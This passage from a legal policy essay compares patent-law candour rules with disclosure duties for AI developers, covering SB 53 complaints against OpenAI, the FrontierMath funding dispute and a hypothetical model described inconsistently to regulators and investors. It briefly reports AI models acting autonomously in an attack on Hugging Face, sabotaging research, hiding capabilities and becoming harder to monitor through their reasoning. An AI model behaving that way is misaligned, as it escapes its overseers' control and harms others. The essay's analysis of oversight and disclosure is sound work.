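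OpenAI's disclosure policy is broader than the patent tests in one respect. Fried and Sabin reported that it favours disclosure even when the significance of an incident is uncertain, whereas all three tests require someone to judge first how important the information is. But the policy is voluntary, and the company decides which incidents qualify. An employee who thinks the safety teams have wrongly kept an incident private can take the matter to senior leadership.

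## Misleading sworn statements and the independence of outside experts

An applicant who makes a false sworn statement largely loses the chance to argue that it was immaterial, because under the *Therasense* exception for egregious misconduct the accuser need not prove that the Office would otherwise have refused the patent. The law is less settled when a declaration is accurate but the examiner does not know that the witness has ties to the applicant. AI developers often cite outside evaluators in their system cards, so a law on safety filings would have to address both false statements and undisclosed ties.

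### Why courts treat a false declaration more severely

An examiner might find an old catalogue that the applicant didn't submit, but could not discover through a search that a witness made up an experiment. In *Refac International, Ltd. v. Lotus Development Corporation*, Judge Lourie (1996) gave another reason to treat misleading affidavits more strictly than omitted documents. An applicant who submits an affidavit means the examiner to rely on it, whereas one who leaves out a redundant document has only skipped an unnecessary step. Lourie therefore called affidavits "inherently material", even when other affidavits in the file make the same point. An inventor who submits several affidavits, one of them misleading, cannot later argue that the honest ones persuaded the examiner.

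A false declaration is also better evidence of intent than a missing document, because carelessness seldom explains a detailed account of an event that never happened.

In *Intellect Wireless, Inc. v. HTC Corporation*, Judge Moore (2013) considered a sworn statement by Daniel Henderson, who had applied for patents on a phone that could receive a picture and the caller's number over a wireless network. The examiner had found prior art, which an applicant could at the time overcome by proving an earlier date of invention. An inventor could rely either on having built a working version, called "actual reduction to practice", or on having filed the patent application, called "constructive" reduction to practice. Henderson swore that his invention "was actually reduced to practice and was demonstrated at a meeting" in July 1993.

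Neither Henderson nor his company had built the invention. A device he described in related applications held preloaded images and could not communicate wirelessly. He also gave the Smithsonian imitation smartphones made of wood and plastic, and sent the Office a press release about the museum's "prototypes".

Intellect argued that the examiner had ultimately relied on constructive reduction to practice, so the false declaration had not won the patents. That defence might have succeeded under the but-for test. Moore held that the false declaration established materiality by itself, because Henderson had never openly corrected it. His replacement declaration, which Moore said "dances around the truth", still mentioned a prototype, a product brochure and commercialisation.

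HTC, the company Henderson's firm had sued, still had to prove intent to deceive. The trial judge inferred that intent from the invented facts and from similar falsehoods in the related applications, and Moore agreed.

### How far the exception extends

The exception covers more than affidavits, as Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Significantly Tightens Doctrine of Inequitable Conduct* pointed out. Winston & Strawn's *Inequitable Conduct* criticised the *Therasense* majority for never clearly defining the exception. In 2012, for example, a federal court in California considered a lawyer's deliberately false statement that a patent owner had paid a fee late by accident. The court decided that the statement was not egregious enough to count as material by itself.

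Judges on the Federal Circuit also disagreed about whether the exception covers false claims to "small entity" status, which entitles an applicant to lower fees. According to Winston & Strawn's *The Future of Egregious Misconduct in Patent Cases*, Judges O'Malley and Prost remarked that such a false declaration would fall within the exception. Judge Newman would have limited the exception to conduct that concerns whether the invention deserves a patent. Her limit would make sense for safety filings too. A developer that misstates its ownership in a New York filing has broken the law, but a court would have little reason to presume that the lie changed anyone's view of the model.

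### Accurate statements from connected witnesses

In *Refac*, the patent's owners lost although nobody had shown that the affidavit contained a false statement. René Pardo and Remy Landau applied in 1970 for a patent on a way of converting source code into a form computers can run. The examiner thought their flow chart was too sketchy for a programmer to work from, and dismissed Pardo's own affidavit as "self serving". Their attorney, Gale Rhodes, suggested getting affidavits from three people other than the inventors. One, Peter Jones, swore that he could have written the program from the application using techniques already known in 1970. The examiner then allowed the claims.

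Jones had worked at the inventors' company for up to eight weeks, less than six months before he signed his affidavit. Landau had taught him the program's internal logic, and Jones had examined its source code and drafted the introduction to its manual. The affidavit mentioned none of this, although its account of his career even included a summer job. Jones was less independent than he seemed. He was also the wrong person to show what a stranger could learn from the application, because he already knew how the program worked. He later testified that he had recognised the flow chart as essentially the one Landau had shown him.

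The trial judge, Sonia Sotomayor, later a Supreme Court justice, held the patent unenforceable. She believed Rhodes, who said that he had asked about Jones's background and that the inventors had not told him about the job. She excused lesser omissions about the other two witnesses, partly because the inventors knew little about patent procedure. On appeal, the owners argued that Jones had offered only an opinion, which the examiner should have disregarded. Lourie replied that this argument deserved a "chutzpah award" and upheld the ruling, but he conceded that losing a patent over a gap in someone's employment history might seem too severe.

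Lourie relied on *Paragon Podiatry Laboratory v. KLM Laboratories* (1993), in which an examiner had asked for statements from a disinterested third party. Three professionals swore that Paragon had never employed them. All three owned shares in Paragon, and at least one had been its paid consultant. The Federal Circuit called the denial a "classic example of a half truth".

In *Ferring B.V. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (2006), Judge Dyk drew a general test from these two decisions. A witness's past relationship with the applicant is material if the relationship was significant and the witness's views on the issue are material.

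Ferring wanted a patent on a hormone tablet that patients could swallow. An older patent had described "peroral" use of the same compound. Ferring's inventor, Hans Vilhardt, said "peroral" meant absorption through the lining of the mouth, and the examiners asked for evidence from a "non-inventor". An appeal board largely accepted his reading in 1990. It still rejected the claims because it found a swallowed tablet obvious from an article reporting that the compound breaks down unusually slowly. Ferring then submitted five declarations disputing this conclusion, and the examiners allowed the patent.

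The examiners did not know that three of the five statements came from scientists with links to Ferring. Iain Robinson had been Ferring's research director and then its paid consultant until the year before. Paul Czernichow had received research funding from the company, and Tomislav Barth had worked on projects it funded. Vilhardt, whose link was known, had sent drafts to Robinson and Barth. Dyk accepted that inventors naturally turn to colleagues for support. He objected only to hiding the connection, and thought disclosure was "not an onerous burden".

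Judge Newman dissented, observing that scientists in a specialised field have usually worked with the companies in it. Ferring had not paid the three for their declarations, and nobody had shown that their science was wrong. The examiners had asked for a non-inventor, who could still have ties to the company. She found no evidence that Vilhardt had even considered whether to mention the links, and some evidence that he knew of only one. The majority had inferred deceit partly from what he "should have known", without a trial.

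Dyk was more persuasive on materiality, because the declarations were largely professional opinions and the examiners needed to know whose opinions they were. Newman had the more persuasive argument on intent, and the court in *Therasense* later supported it by rejecting the "should have known" standard, as the law firm Finnegan (2011) noted.

Cases like these would be harder to win today. Dyk admitted that "we will never know" how the examiners would have weighed the declarations, which is a serious difficulty under a but-for test. Pardo and Landau could argue that the other two affidavits would have been enough. The exception for egregious misconduct may not apply, since an accurate affidavit is not unmistakably false, although the denial in *Paragon* comes close. A legislature that wants developers to disclose their evaluators' ties should therefore require it expressly.

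### Attacking a hostile witness

An applicant can also mislead an official about a witness for the other side. Ohio Willow Wood owned a patent on a liner that cushions the stump of an amputated limb and is made of fabric with gel on the inside only. Its competitor Alps South asked the Patent Office to re-examine the patent. Alps relied on Jean-Paul Comtesse, who had helped develop an earlier liner for another company, Silipos. He testified that no gel leaked through the fabric of that earlier liner. The examiner believed him and rejected the claims.

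On appeal to the Office's board, Ohio Willow Wood's lawyer argued that nothing corroborated Comtesse's testimony and that Comtesse was still earning royalties on the earlier liner. The board discounted the testimony and restored the patent claims. In fact, Comtesse had testified that he had sold his share of Silipos, no longer received royalties and had no stake in the dispute.

In *The Ohio Willow Wood Company v. Alps South, LLC* (2013), the Federal Circuit held that these misstatements, viewed in the light most favourable to Alps, were "tantamount to the filing of an unmistakably false affidavit". The lawyer had made them in a brief and in oral argument, so the exception can apply to unsworn statements. But the court was deciding only whether the case should go to trial.

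At the trial, the judge did not find deceit to be the single most reasonable explanation for the lawyer's conduct. The judge also believed the company's research director, James Colvin, who said he had not known that Comtesse had denied receiving royalties. The false statement about royalties therefore led to no finding of deceit against anyone. The opinion in LAIPLA's *Ohio Willow Wood* (2016) shows that the company instead lost its patent over two letters from 1999, in which a lawyer for Silipos said that Silipos had sold liners with gel only on the inside before Ohio Willow Wood applied for its patent. Colvin knew of the letters but let the board hear that no corroboration existed.

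A developer might use the same tactic against an outside researcher who reports a dangerous capability, for example by falsely telling a regulator that a competitor pays the researcher. A rule about witnesses' ties should therefore cover false claims about a critic's ties as well as failure to disclose those of a friendly expert.

### An expert who never saw the tests

Even an honest outside expert can mislead an official if the applicant controls what the expert sees. In *Apotex Inc. v. Ucb, Inc*, Judge Reyna (2014) described how Bernard Sherman, the founder of the drug company Apotex, patented a way of making tablets of moexipril, a blood-pressure drug, by reacting it with a magnesium compound. His lawyers told the examiner that this reaction did not occur in Univasc, a tablet already on the market. Apotex's own scientists had tested Univasc and found that it contained the drug mainly in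 its reacted form.

Apotex then hired an expert, Michael Lipp, who declared that a specialist would not expect the ingredients to react. Lipp testified that Apotex had asked him to discuss only the documents it supplied, which did not include the test results. Reyna upheld the finding of inequitable conduct under the but-for test, so the court did not have to decide whether the exception applied. But he wrote that Sherman's conduct came close to meeting the exception, and found Sherman's use of the expert "particularly significant and inexcusable".

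The examiner needed to know what Apotex had kept from Lipp more than who had paid Lipp. Similarly, a regulator reading an outside evaluation of an AI model would need to know what the developer had kept from the evaluator.

### Who vouches for a system card

Developers generally publish system cards in the company's name, and California's SB 53 does not require any individual to sign one or swear that it is true. If a card is misleading, the state therefore has no sworn statement from a person who claimed to know the facts.

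SB 53 requires large developers to describe outside evaluators' involvement, but it does not specifically require them to disclose what they paid an evaluator, how many days it had, or which model versions and internal results it could see. The ban on misleading statements might cover some of these omissions. If a developer called an evaluator "independent" without mentioning that it owned shares in the company, a court could well treat the statement as a half-truth. A developer that wrote only "an outside laboratory tested the model" would face less risk of such a finding. Illinois bars financial ties between developers and their auditors, but that rule does not cover everyone who runs a test.

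Some evaluators disclose these limits themselves, which lets readers allow for them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, said in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, involved funding that was disclosed late. The research group Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had funded it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, when earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper at about the same time. FrontierMath was not a regulatory filing, so no official relied on it and the duties discussed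 here did not apply.

In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the organisation's agreement with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure. He said Epoch AI had made a mistake in not being more open, particularly with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions but, according to Besiroglu, had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. He said Epoch AI was keeping some problems back to check results independently.

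Under Dyk's test the relationship would almost certainly be significant, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark on which it reported a score. OpenAI's access to the solutions matters even more than the payment because, like Jones's weeks at the inventors' company, it casts doubt on whether the test measured what it appeared to measure.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems or that its score was false. Epoch AI scored the public version of o3 at only about 10% in April 2025, but it used a newer set of problems and a different model from the one OpenAI had tested in December. OpenAI may also have let the model use more computing power. A reader would need all of these details, as well as the source of the funding, to compare the two scores properly.

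### A declaration that someone could check

A sworn statement that a model is "safe" would add little because, like Sanghera's declaration in *Therasense*, it would be an opinion and therefore hard to prove false. Henderson's claim about July 1993 was easier to disprove, because he had either demonstrated the device or not. The table shows how a developer could replace vague assurances with statements that are easier to disprove.

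| Vague assurance | Statement that a named person could sign | Evidence that could disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| "We tested the model thoroughly before release." | The exact version tested, and every later change to the model or its safeguards | Training and release records |
| "Testing found no serious biological risk." | The date and score of every run of each named test, and that the signatory knows of no others | Test logs, or a message telling the signatory about another run |
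| "Independent experts evaluated the model." | Each evaluator's payments, shares and work for the developer over the past three years | Contracts and payment records |
| "Evaluators had extensive access." | How many days they had, which versions and results they saw, what the developer refused them, and whether it could edit their report | Access logs and correspondence |

The words "knows of no others" protect an honest signatory, but they also help one who avoids asking. The declaration should therefore state whom the signatory asked and which records they searched. An investigator can check those statements too. The signatory could still give an opinion about the model's safety in a separate part that lists the facts behind it.

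California could require the signature under penalty of perjury, as it does for many other official documents. This requirement would help where the federal false-statements law does not apply.

### Would signatories become scapegoats?

A company could withhold the worst results, ask a mid-ranking safety researcher to sign, and blame the researcher when those results came out. The risk is real, since Dorsey, the elderly lawyer whom the Patent Office barred over the *Hazel-Atlas* article, suffered partly because of a payment he had nothing to do with.

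The later patent cases are somewhat reassuring because the courts asked what each person had known. In *Refac* the court blamed the inventors who had kept Jones's job from their attorney, and in *Apotex* the court blamed Sherman and not Lipp. The main penalty in both cases was the loss of the patent, which hurt its owner. A law on safety filings could likewise punish individuals only for statements they knew to be false or misleading, while holding the company liable no matter who signed.

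A safety filing should also require a signature from an executive with the power to delay the release. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the chief executives and chief financial officers of American public companies to certify their financial reports personally. An AI executive could similarly certify that the researcher who signed the test results had access to all of them, and that nobody had pressed the researcher to change what they reported.

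Under these rules, cautious employees could still refuse to sign, and company lawyers could still qualify each statement until it meant very little. A refusal might be the most useful warning a regulator could get, but the company would have every reason to quietly find someone else to sign. The law could require the company to report the refusal and the reasons given, and forbid it to punish the employee.

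## Contradictory statements to different authorities

Patent applicants and AI developers are allowed to change their minds. A developer that reports a low risk in March and a high one in June has probably learned something, and regulators want to hear about it. Lawyers may also argue in the alternative. For example, a company sued for infringement can argue that its product falls outside the patent and that, if the court disagrees, the patent is invalid. The same judge hears both arguments and can see how they fit together.

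A company does wrong when it tells one authority the opposite of what it told another about the same fact and hides the earlier statement. Abbott did this in *Therasense* when it withheld its European briefs. A company that discloses the earlier statement with an explanation does not commit this wrong, even if the explanation is weak.

### An old pH range becomes a discovery

Belcher Pharmaceuticals told the drug regulator that a pH range was old, and later told the Patent Office that the same range was a critical discovery. The Federal Circuit case *Belcher Pharmaceuticals, LLC v. Hospira, Inc* (2021) concerned injectable epinephrine (adrenaline), which has been on the market since about 1938. The drug degrades by oxidising into an impurity and by racemising, which means turning into a less potent mirror-image form. Lowering the pH, which makes the solution more acidic, reduces oxidation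 but increases racemisation. A 1986 pharmacists' handbook gave a pH of about 3.0 to 3.8 as the best compromise.

In November 2012 Belcher asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve its version. It had not done its own studies of the formulation and relied on published literature and data from a Swiss company, Sintetica. Belcher described a manufacturing pH of 2.8 to 3.3 as "old" and proposed a "new" range of 2.4 to 2.6. When the FDA asked about racemisation, Belcher replied that it was a well-known process and that the shift in pH was "a very minor change" needing no further stability studies. The FDA still wanted to know what effect the lower pH would have. Belcher's consultants advised returning to the old range because departing from it would delay approval, and the company did so.

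In August 2014, Belcher's chief executive, Jugal Taneja, applied for a patent on a formulation with a pH of 2.8 to 3.3. The examiner objected that an earlier Canadian application described a similar injection with a pH of 2.2 to 5.0. An applicant can sometimes patent a narrow range inside a known broad one by showing that the narrow range gives unexpected results. Taneja's lawyer therefore answered that the narrow range "was unexpectedly found to be critical" for reducing racemisation. The examiner accepted this and allowed the claims.

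Darren Rubin, Belcher's chief science officer, had worked on both applications. He knew of three things that the examiner never saw:

- Sintetica's product used the range of 2.8 to 3.3.
- Another company, JHP, already sold an epinephrine injection. Belcher had bought three batches and sent them for testing, which gave pH values of 2.9, 2.9 and 3.1.
- A 2004 paper by Stepensky and colleagues described an overlapping range of 3.25 to 3.70. Belcher had cited it to the FDA twice.

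Belcher sued Hospira for infringement. The trial judge held the claims obvious and the patent unenforceable for inequitable conduct, and the Federal Circuit upheld the finding of inequitable conduct in September 2021. Belcher argued that JHP's product added nothing to the Canadian application. The judges replied that Belcher had obtained its patent by insisting that the narrow range was special, so the examiner needed to know about a product already inside that range.

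No document recorded a plan to deceive the Office, so the court inferred intent from what Rubin knew, his central role in both applications and the arguments he had helped to make. Rubin testified that he had thought the other products irrelevant because their makers added extra epinephrine to allow for losses. The trial judge found this implausible and noted that he had repeatedly tried to evade questions.

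Belcher might have been able to explain some of its language. A drug regulator can consider a change minor even if a patent examiner would consider it critical, although here both officials were asking about racemisation. Calling the range "old" is much harder to explain, since a range that another company already used could not also be Belcher's unexpected discovery. As in *Therasense*, though, the contradiction served mainly as evidence of what the people involved knew. The court based its finding of materiality on the withheld prior art.

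### The Patent Office's 2022 notice

Eight days after the *Belcher* ruling, Senators Patrick Leahy and Thom Tillis asked the Patent Office to act against conflicting statements. In their example, a drug company tells the FDA that its product is the same as one already on sale, then directly contradicts this at the Office to get a patent. The law firm Goodwin (2022) explained that examiners might miss such contradictions because companies often make their statements to the FDA in confidential submissions, and even non-confidential statements can be hard to find.

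The USPTO responded in July 2022 with *Duties of Disclosure and Reasonable Inquiry During Examination, Reexamination, and Reissue*, which told applicants to make sure that their statements about an invention to the USPTO and to other agencies are consistent. Anyone who discovers that an earlier position was wrong or inconsistent must promptly correct the record. The USPTO had once suspended a practitioner for four years for failing to correct a declaration.

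The USPTO also called it inappropriate for companies to wall off their patent lawyers from the colleagues seeking FDA approval to keep the lawyers from learning about a contradiction. It reminded examiners that they can demand an applicant's FDA submissions when they reasonably need them, even if the submissions turn out not to be material. It also cited *Bruno v. Acorn*, a 2005 decision in which the Federal Circuit inferred deceit because an official involved in both filings had given prior art to the FDA but not to the USPTO.

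Critics disputed the Office's claim that it was only clarifying existing duties. Chun (2022), writing for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, thought the notice went "far beyond requiring candor" and would disrupt practice. Katzenellenbogen and Stewart (2022), in *What USPTO's Disclosure Duties Notice Says And Doesn't Say*, predicted that patent owners and their challengers would disagree about whether the notice clarified anything.

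The demand for consistency goes further than Rule 56, which requires an applicant to disclose information that contradicts its position but does not forbid the contradiction. A company that told the FDA something mistaken should not repeat the mistake to the Patent Office just to be consistent. The instruction to correct the record works better in that case, and would suit AI developers, whose knowledge of a model changes quickly.

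### OpenAI's "ambiguous" safeguard

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI twice in 2026 of violating California's SB 53. Both times, it alleged that what the company did or published did not match what it had promised in its frameworks.

In February the Midas Project objected to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use of such a model inside the company. Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do. The group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

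OpenAI had given its main answer when it released the model. It wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had recently realised the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It promised to clarify this in future versions.

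In Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, a spokesperson also said OpenAI was confident that it complied with frontier safety laws, including SB 53. According to OpenAI, the model had completed the company's full testing and governance process. OpenAI also said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that judgement.

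In the 2025 framework, the words "in conjunction with" appear in the column describing the risks of a High model. The neighbouring column, which lists the required safeguards, contains no such condition. The Midas Project's reading is closer to the text, although OpenAI can fairly argue that each safeguard addresses the risk listed beside it. OpenAI can also point to a second table, which offers a misalignment safeguards report as a response to long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article presenting the Midas Project's findings, reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

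OpenAI had little evidence about the model's autonomy, and acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It also described results there "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and reported that a US government testing centre had seen the model still making progress after tens of hours. This improvement does not prove that the model had reached the relevant level. But OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that rating out, and it did not apply the same caution to autonomy.

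OpenAI published its interpretation, and the weakness of its tests, in a card that anyone could read, including California officials, so it did not hide a contradiction. If the interpretation is wrong, OpenAI may have failed to follow its framework, which is a separate violation of SB 53. The case would resemble *Belcher* if OpenAI had earlier told another regulator that the safeguards applied to every model rated High and then withheld that statement from California, but nobody has produced such a statement. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

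OpenAI's interpretation also affects what it can argue about later models. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that the models responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). The attack involved newer models, so it does not show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex. But because OpenAI made autonomy the condition for its safeguards, it can't easily call autonomy irrelevant once a model has it. OpenAI told Nolan that the incident was unprecedented, that it was reviewing it with outside advisers and board oversight, and that it would publish a technical report.

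Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework by August. Developers should be free to revise their frameworks, provided outsiders can see what changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some developers' commitments seemed to have weakened without clear justification, and warned that without a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily distinguish a sensible update from a weaker promise. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

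### The missing risk tiers

The September complaint concerns a different document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026. OpenAI designated it as its official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its European one. The document covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines three tiers of severity for each except manipulation.

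Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the Midas Project's finding that OpenAI had released three models without assigning any tiers in their system cards: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It told Forlini that it invests heavily in evaluating emerging risks and developing safeguards, and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, while the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulations. OpenAI had described the relationship between the two documents the same way when it published the newer one in May.

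Each side can cite the text of the second framework. OpenAI committed to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", described most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and did not expressly promise to print a tier in every system card. But it also wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, and that it documents the results in a report that serves as its transparency report for California. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a summary of those results. A tier would be about the shortest summary possible, so the Midas Project has a reasonable case that OpenAI should have included it.

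OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The newer document defines Tier 3 in almost the same words, so readers lost little information about cybersecurity.

The missing tier for loss of control matters more, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk. OpenAI published related findings, including that Astra was significantly less likely to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic computer tasks. However, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the system card reported a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model by reading its written reasoning. Tier 2 includes the ability to evade that kind of monitoring. Readers can therefore guess at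 a tier, but they don't know what OpenAI concluded.

Leaving out a tier does not contradict anything. If OpenAI assessed the tiers but omitted them, the complaint is about an incomplete report. If it never assessed them, its statement that it reviews them would be inaccurate, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements might apply. Nothing in the complaint suggests that OpenAI gave contradictory accounts to different authorities, for example by telling European officials that Astra was in Tier 2 for loss of control while assuring California that it was in Tier 1.

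Having two frameworks is not dishonest. Gallagher described a similar arrangement at Anthropic, which has a detailed voluntary policy and a thinner document written for SB 53. But the more documents a company writes for different readers, the harder it is for any one reader to notice when the documents contradict each other.

### One model described three ways

Suppose a developer uses a new model, Alder, for its own research. In the same month, it describes Alder to investors, to California's Office of Emergency Services, and to the EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission.

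| Recipient | What the developer says | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Alder cannot work for more than an hour without human direction, so the risk of losing control is low | A confidential model report |
| California | An employee approves every change that Alder makes to the company's systems | A confidential summary of internal use |
| Investors | Alder runs research projects for three days at a time with nobody supervising it | A private presentation |

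Each statement is believable by itself and suits its audience. Regulators are more comfortable with a limited, supervised model, while investors will pay more for one that replaces staff.

The developer may be able to reconcile what it told Europe with what it told investors. Alder might complete 99% of one-hour tasks but only 40% of three-day tasks, in which case it is reliable for up to an hour and can sometimes complete tasks that take three days. The two documents might also describe different versions of the model. Neither explanation resolves the contradiction involving California, because an employee cannot approve every change while nobody is supervising.

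Existing laws could punish some of these statements once someone compared them. California's ban on misleading statements might apply, and securities law may protect the investors. But no recipient has reason to suspect the statement it received, and none can see the other two.

The Patent Office's 2022 notice told applicants that marketing and commercial documents can also be material. Sending investor presentations to a safety regulator would follow a similar approach. A developer has an incentive to play down its model's abilities in a safety filing and to exaggerate them to investors, so comparing the two documents helps check both.

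### Cross-filing and its cost

A cross-filing duty would require the developer to send an authority any statement it had made elsewhere that conflicted with its filing, and to explain the conflict. The AI Office and California would each receive the sentence about three unsupervised days. They could start asking questions without knowing which description was true, and an official can compare two sentences without a laboratory or access to the model.

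The duty would also have caught Belcher, since the examiner would have read that the range presented as critical and new was the company's "old" one. It would not have settled either of the Midas Project's complaints, which concern a public interpretation and an omission. It also would not catch a developer that told everyone the same lie. Company lawyers might respond by writing one description vague enough for every audience, so the law would also have to require specific facts, such as how long the model works unsupervised and which version the developer tested.

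The duty should apply to the whole corporate group. OpenAI, for instance, makes one company responsible for complying with California's law and an Irish company for complying with the European code. That is an ordinary arrangement for a multinational, but a duty applied to each company separately would not cover contradictions between their statements. The Patent Office's objection to walling off lawyers applies here too.

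The main drawback is the risk to confidentiality. Safety filings can contain trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. OpenAI described the cyber safeguards section of its GPT-5.3-Codex card as a public summary of an internal report containing details it considered unsuitable for publication. If a developer had to send its full European report to several American states, each copy would add to the risk of a leak, and each state might have different rules about what the public can request. Developers might also stop writing down their franker warnings if they expected them to circulate.

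A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring only the conflicting passages and the explanation. If even those were sensitive, the developer could tell the official that a conflict existed and which authority held the other statement. The official could then demand that statement through a secure channel, much as a patent examiner can demand an FDA submission. In Alder's case, the cross-filing would be three sentences and a paragraph of explanation, with nothing an attacker could use.

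## Whose knowledge counts, and proof of intent to deceive

The developer in the Alder example could have contradicted itself without anyone lying, if three departments wrote the three descriptions and never compared them. A patent court would probably call that a mistake. The duty of candour binds individuals, and a court will find inequitable conduct only if at least one of them knew the truth and meant to deceive the Patent Office. The duty is therefore hard to apply to a large AI company, where the person who knows about a bad test result may never see the safety filing.

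### The people who owe the duty

Rule 56 covers inventors, the attorneys and agents who handle the application, and anyone else who is substantively involved in it and associated with the inventor or owner. USPTO's *Duty of Disclosure, Candor, and Good Faith* (2017) explains that the rule leaves out typists and clerks and applies "only to individuals, not to organizations". A company can still lose its patent because of what one employee hid.

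The duty covers only what these people already know, and the USPTO accepts that someone may have learned a fact years ago without realising it matters to the present application. But in *Brasseler v. Stryker* (2001), the Federal Circuit held that an attorney or applicant who has notice of information that "appears material and questionable" cannot ignore it to avoid disclosing it. An attorney who hears that something went wrong with one experiment therefore has to ask about that experiment, but not about all the others.

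### From a sliding scale to specific intent

Some early Federal Circuit decisions treated gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness, as proof of intent to deceive. The court ended that practice in *Kingsdown Medical Consultants v. Hollister* (1988). *The “Elevated Evidentiary Burden” to Prove Inequitable Conduct* (McMahon and Boyle, 2009) recounts the facts. An examiner had rejected some of Kingsdown's claims as unclear and allowed them only after the company amended them. When Kingsdown's attorney later filed a follow-on application, he copied in the old, rejected wording by mistake. The examiner missed the error, and the Office granted the claims. The trial judge called this gross negligence and inferred intent to deceive. The Federal Circuit reversed because nothing showed that the attorney had meant to mislead. A developer could easily make a similar mistake by pasting last year's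 test results into a new system card.

*Kingsdown* left in place the sliding scale, which let strong proof of materiality make up for weak proof of intent. A challenger was supposed to prove some minimum of both first, but judges did not always insist on it. In *McKesson* (2007), an attorney had related applications before two examiners. One examiner found an earlier patent, and the attorney did not tell the other about it. The Federal Circuit upheld a finding of deceit, reasoning that he knew or should have known how important the patent was. He had testified that he would make the same decisions again, which apparently counted against him, although an honest attorney who thought the patent irrelevant would have said the same.

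In August 2008 one panel of the court ruled that deceit must be the single most reasonable inference from the evidence. Five weeks later, according to McMahon and Boyle, another panel upheld a finding of intent based simply on the importance of the withheld document. The full court settled the conflict in *Therasense* by adopting the stricter rule and abolishing the sliding scale. McMahon and Boyle had warned two years earlier that if courts punished only extreme cases, some applicants would decide they could game the system.

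### A vague memory of a car's navigation system

*American Calcar v. American Honda* (2014) shows how far courts can still go in inferring intent from circumstances. Foley & Lardner's *Federal Circuit Upholds Inequitable Conduct Post Therasense For Withheld Information* describes Calcar's three patents on a system that let drivers look up information about their car, such as its climate control or engine. Obradovich, one of the inventors, was mainly responsible for preparing the application, which mentioned the navigation system in the 1996 Acura RL but left out details of how that system worked. The trial judge found that Calcar's system and the Acura's differed only in the information they held, and that replacing directions with facts about the car would have been obvious.

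Chief Judge Prost, joined by Judge Wallach, upheld the finding of deceit although there was no direct evidence of it. They relied on what Obradovich knew and on the trial judge's view that his testimony was inconsistent and lacked candour. A jury had found the patents not obvious, but Prost answered that the Office applies a lower standard of proof in refusing a claim than a court does. The jury had also advised that there was no inequitable conduct, advice that Prost said the judge was free to disregard.

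Judge Newman dissented. The Office had since re-examined one of the three patents with the missing details before it and confirmed the patent, so she did not see how those details would have led to a refusal. On intent, she thought the trial judge had mistaken a poor memory for dishonesty. In 2005 Obradovich said that he had "played with" the Acura system during a test drive nine years earlier. In 2007 he could not remember whether he had operated it, and in 2008 he again thought that he had played with it.

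Newman was right that this is weak evidence. Her argument about the re-examined patent was also better, because Prost's point about standards of proof is not a reason to discount the Office's own decision. The majority's best evidence was that Obradovich had chosen to describe part of a system he knew more about, but that proves deceit only if he understood why the rest mattered. The author of a safety filing could face similar questions many years later, and would be much better able to answer them with a dated note explaining why a result was left out.

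Courts have also presumed intent to deceive as a punishment. In *Regeneron v. Merus* (2017), Judges Prost and Wallach let a trial judge infer intent to deceive the Patent Office from the patent owner's misconduct in the lawsuit itself, according to Foley & Lardner's *Federal Circuit Finds Regeneron Transgenic Mouse Patent Invalid For Inequitable Conduct*. Judge Newman dissented again.

### Recent rulings

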